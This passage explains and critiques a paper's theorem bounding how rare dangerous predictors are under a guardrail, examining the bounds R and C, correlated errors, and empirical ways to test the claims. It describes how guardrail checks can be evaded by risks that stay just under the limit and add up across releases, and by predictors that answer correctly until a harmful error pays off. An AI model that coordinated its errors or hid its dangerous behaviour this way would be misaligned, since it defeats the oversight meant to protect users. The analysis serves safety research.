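Within each band, the dangerous share is at most C × R by definition. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it is also at most C × R. If R is one in a million and training multiplies the dangerous share by at most 1,000 (C = 1,000), the probability is at most one in a thousand. If training can multiply the share by a million, the bound is 1, which doesn't limit the probability at all.

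The argument therefore depends mainly on the claims that R and C are small. For R, Bengio and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that could gradually harm its users' mental health. Suppose that harming 100 users requires the guardrail to make 100 wrong judgements about each of them. If 1 percent of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction of predictors that made all 10,000 mistakes would be 0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

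The theorem does not assume that errors are independent, and a neural network's errors are unlikely to be, because the network uses the same weights for every question. If all 10,000 wrong judgements came from one mistake, such as treating a friendly tone as a sign of safety, the share could be as high as 1 percent.

The paper's appendix replaces the independence assumption with a geometric model, which treats a predictor's errors as a direction in a space with roughly one dimension for each possible question. Suppose there are a million dimensions, and 10,000 of them are relevant to the harm. If the direction is random, those 10,000 contain 1 percent of the total squared error on average. If a predictor is dangerous only when they contain at least 2 percent, the appendix's formula limits the share of directions that are dangerous to about 10^−850.

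With 1,000 dimensions, of which 10 are relevant, the percentages are the same but the limit is only 0.14. So the result depends heavily on how many ways a network's errors can really vary independently. The paper acknowledges that the rarity could disappear if harmful errors lie along directions in which networks of similar accuracy commonly differ.

Consequence invariance matters for C because training that rewarded consequences could select for dangerous predictors directly. Without that signal, their share can increase only through an accidental connection with something training does reward, such as accuracy or coherence. The authors expect these connections to be weak, but the theorem assumes a limit on C rather than deriving one. A strong connection is conceivable because predicting people well may require internal machinery for planning. If such machinery tends to develop goals, training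 for accuracy would also favour goals.

The paper also gives a separate, simpler result that doesn't require the limit on C. This result covers only the end point of training and assumes that the guarded system would be safe with the exact posterior. A Predictor close enough to the posterior then inherits that safety. The assumption may fail because the guardrail checks one release at a time, and small risks can accumulate. Suppose a harm has a probability of 1 in 1,000 without any releases, and each of 1,000 releases raises its log-odds by 0.009, just below a guardrail limit of 0.01. If these effects add up, the log-odds rise by 9 and the probability of harm reaches about 89 percent.

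The argument also measures harm by the posterior, so a hazard that the dataset gives no reason to expect does not count as a danger. It excludes misuse, uncoordinated mistakes and interactions between Predictors, and it assumes that nobody has designed the prior or the dataset to cause harm.

Neither R nor C can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could train many networks, group them by loss and search each group for predictors that coordinate their errors in a dangerous way. They could also check whether they can predict which networks are dangerous from gradients or other quantities that training responds to. Finding many dangerous networks would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would be weaker evidence for it, because a search can miss a predictor that gives correct answers until a wrong one would cause harm.
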